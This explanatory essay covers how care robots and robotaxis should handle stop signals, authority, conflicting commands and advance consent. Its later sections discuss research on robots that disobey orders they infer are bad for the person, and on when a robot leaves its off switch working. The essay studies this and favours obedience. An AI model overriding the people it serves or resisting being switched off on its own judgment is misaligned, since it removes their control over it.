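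A second way to stop the robot reduces missed stops, even if neither method is perfect. If voice recognition misses 20 per cent of stops and a user fails to press the button in time in 10 per cent of cases, both fail only 2 per cent of the time if the failures are independent. Failures of voice control and a mouth joystick are not independent, because a user with a mouthful of food can't use either. A button beside the head is a better backup for either. A second method also increases false alarms. If each method halts one lift in 20 by mistake, the two together halt nearly one in ten. Extra equipment also gets in the way. Ko, who had a laptop, a mouth joystick and an emergency stop all close to his face, compared the robot's movements to threading a needle.

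The robot can also require a regular signal and stop when it is absent. While gathering data for their system, Padmanabha and colleagues had some people hold down a button to move the fork towards their mouths, and the fork stopped when they let go. Most of the ten people with motor impairments in *Evaluating Customization of Remote Tele-operation Interfaces for Assistive Robots* (2023) preferred a similar press-and-release control. Holding a button is tiring, though, and as with an enabling device, some people can't do it reliably, for example because a tremor repeatedly interrupts the signal.

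A machine can supply the regular signal instead. The feeding robot that Ko used checks 60 times a second that its force sensor and emergency button are connected and that nobody has pressed the button. If half a second passes without an "all clear", the arm stops. This requires no effort from the user, but it does not show that they can still reach the button, which may have slipped down the side of the chair. Asking the user to press it before each meal would be an easy way to check.

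### What the law requires

Requirement 1.1.6(f) of the European Union's Machinery Regulation requires makers to consider the need to adapt controls to "the foreseeable characteristics of the operators". A maker of care robots can foresee tremor, slurred speech and paralysis. The Regulation also requires emergency stops to be quickly accessible, so a maker would find it hard to defend one that the intended user can't reach. But the Regulation defines an "operator" as someone who operates, installs or maintains the machine. If a carer controls the robot, a maker could argue that the person it is lifting is not an operator. A European ergonomics standard for machinery, published in Britain by BSI, applies its principles to all ranges of human abilities.

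The Regulation also limits calibration. Neither operators nor the machine's own learning may change its settings in ways that could lead to hazardous situations. A maker could let Ana raise the threshold for her palm, but would have to set an upper limit or make sure she had another way to stop the robot.

Some of these robots are medical devices. The Obi3 is classed as one in both the United States and the EU. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires makers to consider the medical and physical conditions of intended users, and it explicitly mentions design for disabled people. If a medical device is also a machine, more specific machinery requirements can also apply.

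The European Accessibility Act, which has applied since June 2025, covers a fixed list of products and services that includes smartphones and general-purpose computers, but not robots. Listed products that use speech must offer an alternative to vocal input. A voice assistant built into a phone is therefore probably covered, while the same assistant in a care robot may not be. EU equality law can still require an employer to make reasonable adjustments for a disabled worker who can't use a robot's controls. In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act mainly places duties on employers, public bodies and businesses such as hospitals, rather than on robot makers.

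### When a person with dementia resists

Someone with advanced dementia may be unable to say "stop", learn a set of commands or remember what a button is for. They may instead push a hand away, clamp their mouth shut or turn their head. Even an experienced nurse can't always tell which of these movements are commands and which are only cues.

Research ethics does not require that distinction. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, researchers should respect the dissent of a person who can't give informed consent. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 generally forbids researchers to do anything to which such a person appears to object, "whether by showing signs of resistance or otherwise". This holds even if the study has formal approval and the family supports it. If a participant keeps pulling off a sensor, for example, the researchers have to stop.

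There are good reasons to treat care robots similarly. Resistance may be the only way the person can still refuse. A relative who agreed to robotic washing last month could not know that today's water would be too hot. The same Act also counts it as restraint to use force to do something a person resists, and a carer may do this only if it is a necessary and proportionate way to prevent harm. A robot that kept washing a struggling person would be using such force without anyone having judged it necessary.

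The main objection is that care, unlike research, is often not optional. If a robot gave up whenever someone turned away, that person could go hungry or develop sores from lying in wet clothes. Someone may also resist without meaning to refuse, because they are cold or do not recognise what is on the fork as food. Many people with advanced dementia have paratonia, which makes their muscles involuntarily resist when someone else moves their limbs. The research rule makes an exception for actions meant to protect the person from harm or to reduce pain or discomfort.

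This objection is convincing against a rule that resistance ends care permanently, but less so against a rule that it stops the robot for now. Cold and pain are also reasons to stop. Changing how care is given can also reduce resistance. In a 2004 trial with 73 nursing home residents who became agitated during bathing, Philip Sloane and colleagues had staff either adapt showers to each resident or wash residents in bed under warm towels. Aggressive incidents fell by 53 per cent with the adapted showers and 60 per cent with the towels. In a Norwegian trial of 352 residents with dementia, published in 2011, Bettina Husebø and colleagues found that systematic pain treatment reduced agitation by 17 per cent.

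Human carers delivered the care in both trials, and there is little evidence on how people with dementia respond to robots that touch them. Fairman's feeding trial excluded people whose cognitive impairments would have prevented meaningful participation. Until there is better evidence, a robot that meets resistance should go to a safe state. It could then try once more after warming the cloth or slowing down. Paratonia tends to ease with slower movement, although a relaxed arm does not prove the person is willing. If the person resists again, the robot should call a carer, who can look for the cause and decide whether the care can wait.

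## Whose signals a robot should obey

A robot can interpret a signal correctly and still have no reason to obey it, because the person giving it may lack authority, meaning the right to have a machine act on their signals. If a burglar shouts "unlock the door" through a letterbox, the words are clear, but the burglar has no right to be let in. J. L. Austin made a similar point about orders between people. If one castaway on a desert island tells another to pick up wood, the other can answer that he doesn't take orders from him, but a ship's crew can't say that to the captain, because the captain has authority over them.

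The people around a robot can have different kinds of authority. Suppose a robot helps residents stand in a care home. The home is the robot's owner. The resident being helped is the person being touched, and whoever directs the robot, either the resident or a nurse, is the current user. A visiting daughter is a bystander, and a firefighter evacuating the building is an official. A grandson who wants a ride on the robot is a child, and a stranger who pretends to be the nurse is an impostor. These roles can overlap. If the robot picks up the grandson, he is both a child and the person being touched.

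A person's authority also covers only some robots and some commands. A traffic officer can direct a driverless taxi but can't order a care robot to lift a patient. The taxi's passenger can choose the destination but can't order the car to drive through a red light.

### Police officers and traffic lights

California's Vehicle Code requires drivers to obey traffic signals unless a police or traffic officer directs otherwise. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which most European countries have joined, also puts an official's instructions above signs and lights. It requires officials who direct traffic to be easy to identify from a distance, day and night, so that drivers can see who has authority.

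A driverless car has to work out what an arm movement means and whether the person making it is entitled to direct traffic. Typically, cameras and laser scanners detect a person, and software estimates the positions of the shoulders, elbows and wrists and tracks them from one image to the next to distinguish "come on" from "stop". The car also has to work out which driver a traffic officer is addressing, because officers often stop traffic on one road with one arm while waving on traffic from another.

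The evidence that someone is entitled to direct traffic is mostly circumstantial, such as a uniform or bright vest, a position in the middle of the junction, a police car with flashing lights, and the behaviour of other drivers. None of it is conclusive, since road workers also wear bright vests and someone standing in a junction may be drunk. A car should require much better evidence of authority for "go" than for "stop", because obeying an impostor's "go" at a red light could cause a crash.

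A self-driving car can request help from remote staff when its software is unsure. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, said in 2024 that its staff can tell a car that a lane is closed or suggest a path, while the car still makes the driving decisions. This works well for a car that has already stopped, but it is less useful when the software is confident and wrong, because the car then won't request help.

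### The Waymo recalls of November 2026

On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed two recalls with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). One concerns intersections where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand, and the other closed freeway lanes. Each seems to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Such a recall is a formal notice of a safety defect, which the company can often fix with a software update.

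The recall over intersections followed a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo followed an officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. So the car apparently recognised the officer and the gesture, but stopped obeying once it could no longer see the officer. On 6 November, Waymo completed an update intended to make its cars respond better to manual commands at intersections.

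To prevent this error, a car has to treat an officer's "stop" as still in force when a lorry passes between them. Canadian train crews have a similar rule for a signaller who disappears from view. But the officer may have left once the traffic lights were working again, so after a while the car should contact remote staff.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes earlier cases in which Waymo cars stopped for a school bus, or began to, and then drove on while its red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up buses, which may have contributed to the problem. According to Claims Journal, NHTSA began investigating in November 2026 whether Waymo's remedy had worked, because most of the violations happened after the company said the remedy was installed.

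The freeway problem also recurred. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed in July, describes cars that could drive at speed into construction zones because they failed to recognise the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The November recall lists eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars drove into lanes that a construction crew had closed with cones. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents. In late November, it was still working on a remedy and keeping its cars off freeways.

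In the best-known incident, California Highway Patrol officers were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco while debris was cleared. They were running a "traffic break", in which patrol cars with their lights on zigzag slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). A Waymo edged towards a gap, and a patrol car swerved to close it (Potter, *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*). The Waymo eventually returned to the queue.

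Reports disagree about when the blockade incident happened. Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, places it on Tuesday 10 November, but that was the day a television station shared the video, and the Highway Patrol had not yet commented. Potter, writing after the Highway Patrol had confirmed what happened, dates it to Friday 6 November. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates an incident in which three Waymos entered a construction closure to 5 November, and Rivers puts that incident a day before the blockade, so 6 November is very probably correct. Waymo completed the update for the hand-signal recall on 6 November too, so the recall was not a response to the blockade.

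The Waymo seems not to have recognized what the officers were signaling, though their authority was never in doubt. The zigzagging, like the wave of Grice's policeman, works only if the driver understands it. The swerve into the gap worked without that understanding, like the policeman standing in the road. Hogan was also confused by his first traffic break, but he stayed behind the patrol car because it was obviously a police car doing something deliberate. Driverless cars could follow the same rule and never overtake a police vehicle with its lights on unless an officer waves them past.

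California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that the ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems. Waymo then suspended freeway trips nationwide.

### Contacting the company instead of the car

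California had already given officials ways to control robotaxis without gestures. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the rules in April. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and provide a two-way voice link and access to a manual override. Local emergency officials can also send a company an electronic directive that closes an area to its cars. The company must direct any cars inside to leave within two minutes of receiving the message.

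Maxwell describes this as a duty to clear the area within two minutes. The DMV's wording suggests that the company has two minutes to tell its cars to leave, and the cars may take longer to get out if the streets are blocked.

Several of these powers come from a 2024 state law, AB 1777. The law also provides for remote staff to immobilise a car and for emergency officials to move it or have it moved, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). If a car breaks a traffic law, police can now issue a notice of noncompliance to the company. A company can lose its licence for repeated or severe violations, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*.

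These rules suggest that regulators don't think it's enough for a car to read gestures. A phone line makes authority easier to check, because a trained person can ask who is calling, while a car has to judge a uniform from a distance. A directive can also convey more than a gesture can, such as "stay out of these four blocks until further notice". Directives can tell cars to leave an area as well as stay out of it, and the rules allow only officials to issue them.

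But a phone call is too slow for many situations. At 105 km/h, a car travels almost 900 metres in 30 seconds, and an officer at a busy junction can't phone a company about every car that approaches. Potter reports that the officers had no contact with Waymo during the traffic break, even though the new rules had taken effect in July. The car was about to pass them, and they had a patrol car they could use to block it. An electronic directive would also have worked poorly, because a traffic break moves along the road and may be over in minutes. Cars will therefore still need to understand officers directing traffic in front of them.

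### Anyone may stop it, few may start it

Cranes and trains have to obey a stop signal from almost anyone, but only a few people can tell them to move. Applying this rule to every robot would require some changes to handle a prankster, a child, or a patient who disagrees with a nurse.

Suppose a teenager raises a palm at a delivery robot on a pavement, for fun, and the robot stops. Obeying the gesture gives him little extra power, because the robot would also stop if he stood in its way, but a gesture takes less effort and works from farther away. If the robot also had to stay stopped until he withdrew the signal, he could strand it by walking away.

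A bystander should be able to interrupt a robot but not keep it stopped indefinitely. A delivery robot could wait several seconds, check for hazards and ask a remote operator whether to go on. If the bystander keeps signalling, the operator should look through the robot's cameras before letting it continue, because the bystander may have noticed something the sensors can't detect.

A home robot should stop when a child shouts "stop!", whether the child is playing or is the first to see that the robot is about to run over the cat. Commands to start something are different, because it matters who gives them. In 2017, American news outlets reported that a six-year-old in Texas had ordered a dollhouse and a large tin of biscuits by talking to her parents' Amazon smart speaker. After a television presenter in San Diego repeated her words on air, viewers complained that their own speakers had tried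 to order dollhouses. The speakers had recognised the request but had not checked whether the person making it was allowed to buy anything.

A robot could accept potentially harmful instructions only from people the household has chosen, and let anyone ask for a song. It shouldn't decide whom to obey by guessing people's ages from their voices, because some adults have high voices and some teenagers have deep ones. If a child tells a care robot to stop lifting his grandfather, the robot should pause if it can hold the man safely, then ask him whether to continue. It should follow the grandfather's answer, since he is the one being lifted.

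When the robot is touching the child, the child's "stop" should count for more. Parents often keep combing a protesting child's hair, and they are usually entitled to. But a parent can feel a knot and judge when a complaint has turned into pain. A robot that can't do this should stop and leave the combing to the parent.

The hospital case is harder. A nurse tells a robot to help a patient out of bed after a hip operation, and the patient says no. The nurse probably knows better than the patient why moving soon after surgery matters, and the robot belongs to the hospital. But adults who can make the decision are allowed to refuse treatment, even unwisely. In 1914 the American judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that such a person has a right to determine "what shall be done with his own body". The robot should stop the lift when the patient refuses, and it shouldn't start again just because the nurse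 repeats the order. The nurse can try to persuade the patient, and the robot can help once the patient agrees.

Letting only a few people start a robot is therefore too weak a protection when the robot touches people. The robot needs both an instruction from someone with authority and the agreement of the person it will touch. If the patient may be unable to decide, the robot should stop for now and leave the judgement to the staff, as it should when a person with dementia resists.

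If a nurse has ordered bed rest and the patient tells the robot "help me stand up", the robot should decline and call the nurse. In a 2005 case brought by a patient, Leslie Burke, the English Court of Appeal held that the right to refuse treatment does not include a right to demand it. But the robot must not hold the patient down if they get up on their own.

With these changes, the rule separates the power to interrupt a robot from the power to keep it stopped:

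| Person | Can interrupt it | Can keep it stopped | Can start or redirect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Yes | Yes, once nobody is relying on it for support | Yes, unless the person being touched refuses |
| Current user | Yes | Yes | Yes, within safety limits and with the agreement of anyone being touched |
| Person being touched | Yes | Yes | Only if also the current user |
| Bystander | Yes | Until someone has checked | No |
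| Official | Yes | Within their legal powers | Within their legal powers |
| Child | Yes | As a bystander, user or person being touched | Harmless tasks only |
| Impostor | Yes | Until someone has checked | No |

The limit on the owner matters if a company rents out care robots. The company may be entitled to take back a robot when a customer stops paying, but not to switch it off while it is helping the customer out of a chair. The table also allows for emergencies, such as evacuations, in which the law lets an official act against someone's wishes.

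### Harassment by stopping

Letting anyone stop a robot also lets them use it against the people who depend on it. In 2024 a woman in San Francisco filmed two men who blocked her Waymo robotaxi by standing in front of it and asked for her phone number. Stopping is normally the safe response to a person in the road, but here it kept the passenger within the men's reach.

Harassers can trap a passenger in a driverless car by standing in its way, because the car should not drive into them. If the car also stopped for a raised palm, they could do this from the pavement. A passenger therefore needs a quick way to reach remote staff, who can call the police and look for a safe way out. If its path is clear, the car should also give more weight to a passenger's request to leave than to a stranger's repeated signals to stay.

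The California State Assembly paper mentions activists who immobilised robotaxis with traffic cones in 2023 as a protest. A stationary car can block a bus or an ambulance. In January 2023, San Francisco's transport authority described a series of emergency calls about driverless cars obstructing traffic. Some of the unplanned stops lasted minutes and others hours, though people had not necessarily caused them on purpose.

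Sudden stops are also risky. The same paper cites research finding that 58 per cent of the driverless-car crashes reported to California's DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. That is a reason not to brake hard whenever someone waves from the pavement, although it doesn't show that needless braking caused the crashes, since drivers can also run into a car that brakes for a good reason. When the evidence of danger is weak, the car can slow down gently and pull over.

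It is hard to know how common deliberate harassment is. California now requires companies to report when a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and needs a person to drive it away. The report must include how long the car was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. If companies also had to report whether someone stopped the car on purpose, regulators could judge how much protection passengers need.

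These problems justify limiting how long a stranger can stop a robot and how abruptly the robot reacts, but not ignoring strangers altogether, because a stranger may be the only person who can see a child behind the wheels.

### What identity checks cost

People can forge signs, uniforms and voices, so a robot should not treat any of them as proof of authority when a mistake could be dangerous. It can check identity by comparing a voice or face with stored recordings, or by asking for a code or a registered wristband. But every check sometimes rejects the right person. If a voice check wrongly rejects its user 3 per cent of the time and the user gives 40 instructions a day, the robot will refuse about one a day.

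Some people would also be rejected more often than others. A cold, a bad night's sleep or Parkinson's can change someone's voice, so a voice check may fail most often for people who rely heavily on the robot. A person with dementia may forget a code, and a wristband can end up in the laundry. An unregistered substitute carer may be unable to operate the robot on the first morning, when the user needs to get to the toilet.

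Identifying a user by voice or face also affects other people's privacy. To find its user in a room, a robot may have to analyse every face and voice there, including those of visitors who haven't agreed to it. EU data protection law treats biometric data used to identify someone as especially sensitive. A button on the arm of a chair collects no such data, and whoever presses it is probably the person in the chair.

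A robot can often use a speaker's position instead of their identity to decide how much weight to give a command. For example, a robot that is holding someone can give that person's "stop" special weight without knowing who they are. Its contact sensors detect that it is holding a person, and several microphones together can estimate whether a voice comes from the same place. This would be less reliable if a carer were leaning over the user, but mistaking the carer's "stop" for the user's would do little harm.

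Checks are easiest to justify for instructions that could hurt someone, such as starting a lift, and one check could cover a whole session of care. Playing music doesn't need a check, and "stop" shouldn't need one either. If "stop" required the same voice check, the check would block about one genuine "stop" in 33, in addition to those the robot failed to hear.

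## What to do when signals conflict

A person authorized to direct a robot can still give it contradictory signals. A user who says "keep going" while raising a palm has probably given two commands, and the robot can't follow both. Designers can make the robot obey explicit instructions unless it receives a dedicated stop signal, such as a button press or the word "stop". Or they can make it treat everything the person does, including giving spoken instructions, as evidence of what they want.

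### The case for obeying instructions

Obedience makes a robot predictable. If users know that only the button and the word "stop" will end a lift, they can gasp, wince or look out of the window without worrying that they will interrupt it. Engineers can also test a short list of stop signals far more thoroughly than software that interprets faces.

Obeying commands also respects people's choices. An adult may decide that getting out of the chair is worth some pain. A robot that halts at every wince keeps interfering with that decision, and someone who depends on the robot can't easily stop using it.

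People don't always use the stop signals they have. A frightened user may push at the robot's arm instead of pressing the stop button beside them. In Stiber and colleagues' pause-and-ask experiment, one participant reported a mistake only because the robot asked.

A rule to obey commands doesn't settle what a robot should do when a raised palm conflicts with another instruction. If the robot's list of stop signals includes a raised palm, it has two conflicting commands, and the legal priority of stopping is a good reason to follow the palm. If the list leaves the palm out, the robot will ignore a gesture that most people would understand at once. The robot will ignore a gasp whether or not the palm is on the list.

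### Treating behaviour as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose a general method for learning from many kinds of signal. They treat each signal as a choice from a set of options and assume that people usually pick the better option but sometimes make mistakes. The designer has to specify which options the person had and what robot behaviour each one stands for. For example, someone who switches a robot off could have let it finish its movement, so the robot can infer that this person preferred it to stay where it was.

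The model gives each option a probability that depends on its value to the person:

probability of an option = exp(β × its value) ÷ sum of exp(β × value) over all the options

The number β describes how reliably people choose what is better for them. Suppose a robot is lifting a user, and continuing is worth −3 to the user if the lift hurts and +3 if it doesn't, while stopping is worth 0 either way. If β is 1, a user in pain stops the robot with a probability of 95 per cent and a comfortable user with a probability of 5 per cent, so a stop is strong evidence of pain. If β is 0.1, the probabilities are 57 and 43 per cent, so a stop is very weak evidence of pain.

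The same calculation applies to words, pushes and the off switch. It also helps a robot avoid taking words too literally. A robot told "do not go into the water" could comply by never moving, but a person who wanted it to stay still would have said so. Jeon and colleagues suggest that robots could also learn from which kind of signal a person chooses. If a user grabs for the stop button when they could have said "slower", something is probably badly wrong.

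The weak point is that the robot has to guess which options the person had in mind. A user who says "keep going" prefers continuing to some alternative. They want the lift if they believe the robot would otherwise lower them gently into the chair, but if they believe it would leave them hanging in a crouch, they may only want to get out of that position. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can guess the options wrong, and that one with a mistaken model of people may do more harm by adapting to them than by following its designer's settings.

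The method also works poorly for gasps, because people don't choose to gasp. A robot can still use a gasp as evidence if its designers know how often people gasp when they want it to stop and how often they gasp when they don't. The designers have to learn this by observing people rather than by assuming that people are rational.

### Why a robot would let itself be stopped

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a robot that tries to benefit a person should leave its off switch working. The robot is considering an action but doesn't know whether it would be good for the person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to allow or stop it.

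Suppose a care robot estimates a 90 per cent chance that finishing a lift is worth +10 to the user and a 10 per cent chance that it is worth −30. Stopping is worth 0.

| What the robot does | Expected value to the user |
|---|---|
| Acts at once | 6.0 |
| Switches itself off | 0 |
| Waits, and the user always decides correctly | 9.0 |
| Waits, and the user decides wrongly 10% of the time | 7.8 |
| Waits, and the user decides wrongly 40% of the time | 4.2 |

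Waiting is usually best because the user blocks the lift when it would be bad for them. The benefit depends on the robot's uncertainty. If the robot were certain that the lift was good, it would treat any stop as a mistake and gain nothing by waiting.

The benefit also depends on the person's judgement. In this example, the robot does better by ignoring the user if they decide wrongly more than a quarter of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child a big red off switch. They add that this reasoning would not apply to an adult with a physical disability. A care robot that mistook slurred speech for poor judgement would wrongly apply it to such an adult.

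*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) argues that the original paper's mathematical assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the person's errors are usually unrealistic. It calculates the robot's best choice for any pattern of belief and error, but the robot still needs to know how often the person is wrong.

The model also leaves out any harm from waiting. In the example, waiting for a user who always decides correctly is worth 3 more than acting at once. If the wait harms the user by more than 3, because they have to hold a painful crouch, the robot should not wait.

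### When a robot should disobey

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that infers the person's preferences from their orders and does what seems best for them. The paper proves that the ideal inferring robot never does worse on average, and that it does better if the person is not perfectly rational, but only by sometimes disobeying. As it learns more, it disobeys more often, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person.

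The proof assumes that the robot's model includes everything the person cares about. In simulations, robots whose models left something out disobeyed too often, and some did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Suppose a care robot's model includes only pain, speed and the risk of falling. Its user wants to be on her feet when her grandson arrives, so she says "keep going" during a painful lift. The robot would wrongly classify her order as a mistake because its model doesn't include her wish to be standing when he arrives.

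Including irrelevant considerations did much less harm, because it made the robots more obedient than necessary but they still did better than blindly obedient ones. Milli and colleagues also propose a check for missing considerations. The robot obeys a person's first few orders whatever its own reasoning, and records how often it would have chosen to follow them. If it would often have refused, its model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

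This is good advice, but it doesn't resolve the conflict between the palm gesture and "keep going", since following either command means disobeying the other. The robot can halt for a few seconds and ask before choosing.

The best compromise is probably for the robot to use inference only to decide when to pause, and then to ask the person what to do next and follow the answer. It could briefly halt a lift because the person grimaced, but it could not abandon the lift for that reason. This preserves most of the respect for people's choices that makes obedience attractive, but it doesn't settle how much evidence the robot needs before it pauses.

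### A rule for pausing

Let p be the probability that the person wants the robot to stop, F the cost of a needless pause (a false alarm), and M the cost of a missed stop. If the robot pauses, it makes an error only if the person wanted to continue, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If it continues, the expected cost is p × M. Pausing is better when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

which is the same as

p > F ÷ (F + M)

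Failing to stop during a lift when the person wants the robot to stop can be much worse than pausing briefly without need. When it is, the robot should sometimes pause even if the chance that the person wants it to stop is below 50%. A 50% threshold would be right if both errors were equally bad.

Suppose we divide an hour of lifting into ten-second intervals, and the person wants to stop in 1 per cent of them. A detector of gasps and grimaces fires in 60 per cent of those intervals and in 5 per cent of the rest. These numbers are only illustrative. When the detector fires,

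p = (0.01 × 0.60) ÷ (0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.11

When the detector fires, the person probably still wants to continue. But if a missed stop is 50 times as bad as a needless pause, the robot should pause because p, the probability that the person wants it to stop, is above the threshold of 1 ÷ 51, or about 0.02. When the detector doesn't fire, p is about 0.004, so the robot should carry on.

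When the robot is deciding whether to start, the serious error is now lifting someone who doesn't want it, and the minor one is failing to lift someone who does. If the serious error is again 50 times as bad as the minor one, the robot should start only if the probability that the person wants to be lifted exceeds 50 ÷ 51, or about 0.98. If people want to start in 1 per cent of intervals, a signal would have to be almost 5,000 times as common in those intervals as in the others to meet this standard. A clear instruction may be that distinctive, but a glance or a gasp is not.

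Under this rule, the robot would pause needlessly about 18 times an hour and correctly about twice, since an hour has 360 ten-second intervals. If a lift takes a minute, about a quarter of lifts would include at least one needless pause. At this level of accuracy, pausing is worthwhile only if a missed stop is more than about 8 times as bad as a needless pause.

That ratio can change during a lift. A pause does little harm when the user has barely left the seat. In a deep crouch that the user can't hold, a pause might be a fifth as bad as a missed stop, and the same gasp would no longer be enough reason to pause. The robot could slow down instead, or ask its question while still moving.

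A maker could use the rule to justify almost any design by choosing a convenient value for M. Users also differ. Someone with brittle bones may want a pause at every wince, while someone whose joints are stiff but sturdy may prefer to finish the lift without stopping. Users suffer the consequences of both errors, so they should be able to set the ratio themselves within safe limits.

### When users switch detection off

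The calculation assumes that people leave the detector on, but they often disable safety features that annoy them. In a 2018 study, Ian Reagan and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research organisation, checked nearly 1,000 cars brought in for servicing. Frontal crash prevention systems were on in 93 per cent of the cars that had them, but systems for keeping drivers in their lane were on in only 51 per cent.

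A less sensitive detector can therefore do more good than a sensitive one. The table compares two detectors with no detector, counting a needless pause as 1 and a missed stop as 50. It leaves out stops that people request in words.

| Detector | Fires when the person wants to stop | Fires when they don't | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 180 |
| Sensitive | 60% | 5% | 90 |
| Strict | 40% | 1% | 112 |

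The sensitive detector is better if everybody leaves it on. But if more than about a quarter of users switch it off, and nobody switches off the strict one, the strict detector does less harm overall. Makers should therefore measure both how accurate a detector is and how many users still have it on after several months.

### What questions cost

A robot that pauses to ask a question also takes up the person's attention. In *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming* (Mannem, Macke and colleagues, 2023), 30 people walked across a room in time with a metronome while remembering ten words. They rated a robot as significantly less helpful when it asked where they were going so that it could fetch the right pen, although they remembered the words only slightly less well. But the robot brought the right pen whatever they answered, so participants never saw a question prevent a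 mistake.

In *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), 18 people tidied objects in a simulated home and taught a robot about them, for example whose cup was whose. The robot asked questions during the task, asked them afterwards, or left the teaching to the user. Overall workload did not differ significantly across the three approaches. Eleven of the 18 liked questions during the task best, partly because they could still see the object they were being asked about, but some felt interrupted.

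People seem to tolerate questions better when a mistake would be serious. In *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration*, 32 people worked with a robot that either confirmed its understanding aloud or simply acted. Confirmations increased reported effort, but slightly less when people were preparing a pretend injection for a critically ill patient than when they were stocking shop shelves. One participant sometimes "just wanted to press a skip button" even though the robot had understood correctly. In the medical task, people valued the checks. In the seriousness of a mistake, a lift is more like the injection than the shelves, but it is also a daily routine, and none of these studies tested how people feel about questions after they have heard them many times.

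*Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) says that the timing of a robot's questions matters as well as their number, and that robot researchers have often responded by keeping interaction to a minimum. A care robot can't wait until it has finished lifting someone to ask "are you all right?", but it can ask some questions in advance, such as whether the user usually gasps when standing up.

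Some of the methods for limiting questions would be risky during a lift. *PACT* (2026) proposes a score that rewards correct help and penalises questions:

score = accuracy ÷ (1 + questions per step)

In the example above, a care robot that never paused would be right in 99 per cent of the intervals and score 0.99. One that paused and asked whenever the detector fired would be right in 99.6 per cent but score 0.94. The robot that never asks scores higher because the score penalises a missed stop no more than any other mistake.

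The robot in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) asks a question only if its uncertainty outweighs the penalty for interrupting. That penalty is highest right after a question and then falls. This is sensible for avoiding pestering someone who is cooking, but not during a lift, when a new pain can begin just after the last question.

### "Keep going even if I cry out"

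Pausing to ask works badly for someone who expects to protest but wants the robot to continue. Suppose a patient needs a robot to bend a stiff knee after surgery. The exercise hurts, and pausing at every cry would prolong it. Before the session, the patient says, "Keep going even if I cry out."

The decision rule can account for this advance instruction. If this patient cries out as often when they want to continue as when they want to stop, a cry is not evidence that they want to stop. The probability that they want to stop stays at 1 per cent, below the 2 per cent threshold, so the robot should continue.

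But the patient may change their mind during the exercise. Philosophers call an instruction to ignore one's own later protests a Ulysses contract, after the hero who wanted to hear the Sirens. He had his crew tie him to the mast and told them not to release him, however much he begged. Some people with bipolar disorder similarly consent in advance to treatment they expect to refuse when they are ill, and Dutch law has provided for such declarations since 2008.

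For the patient with the stiff knee, the argument goes like this:

1. A competent adult may accept pain for the sake of a goal.
2. The patient can predict that they will protest while still wanting to continue.
3. What the patient decided calmly is a better guide to their wishes than what they do in pain.
4. The robot can tell the expected protests from signs of injury.
5. Therefore, the robot should continue when the patient protests.

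People may accept pain for a goal, as they do when they run marathons or get tattoos. Whether they can predict their own protests depends on experience. A patient who has done an exercise ten times knows what it feels like, unlike one about to do it for the first time. So if a patient tells a robot in advance to continue despite protests, the robot should be more willing to accept that instruction in a later session than in the first.

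The weakest premise is that the calm decision is a better guide. The crew could ignore Ulysses because the Sirens' song had destroyed his judgement, and a severe manic episode can also leave someone unable to make a decision about treatment. A patient with an aching knee can usually still decide, and may have learned that the exercise hurts more than they expected when they gave the instruction. Sometimes the earlier decision is still the better one, for instance if the patient always wants to give up at the eighth bend and is always glad afterwards to have finished, but the patient has to be the one who says so.

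A robot can't reliably tell from a patient's cry whether their knee is stretching or tearing. A physiotherapist has a hand on the joint and may feel that something is wrong. The robot therefore needs limits on force and angle that apply whatever the patient has agreed to.

The main objection to the argument is that people can withdraw consent, even halfway through a treatment. If the robot continues after that, it is treating the patient without consent, regardless of the earlier instruction.

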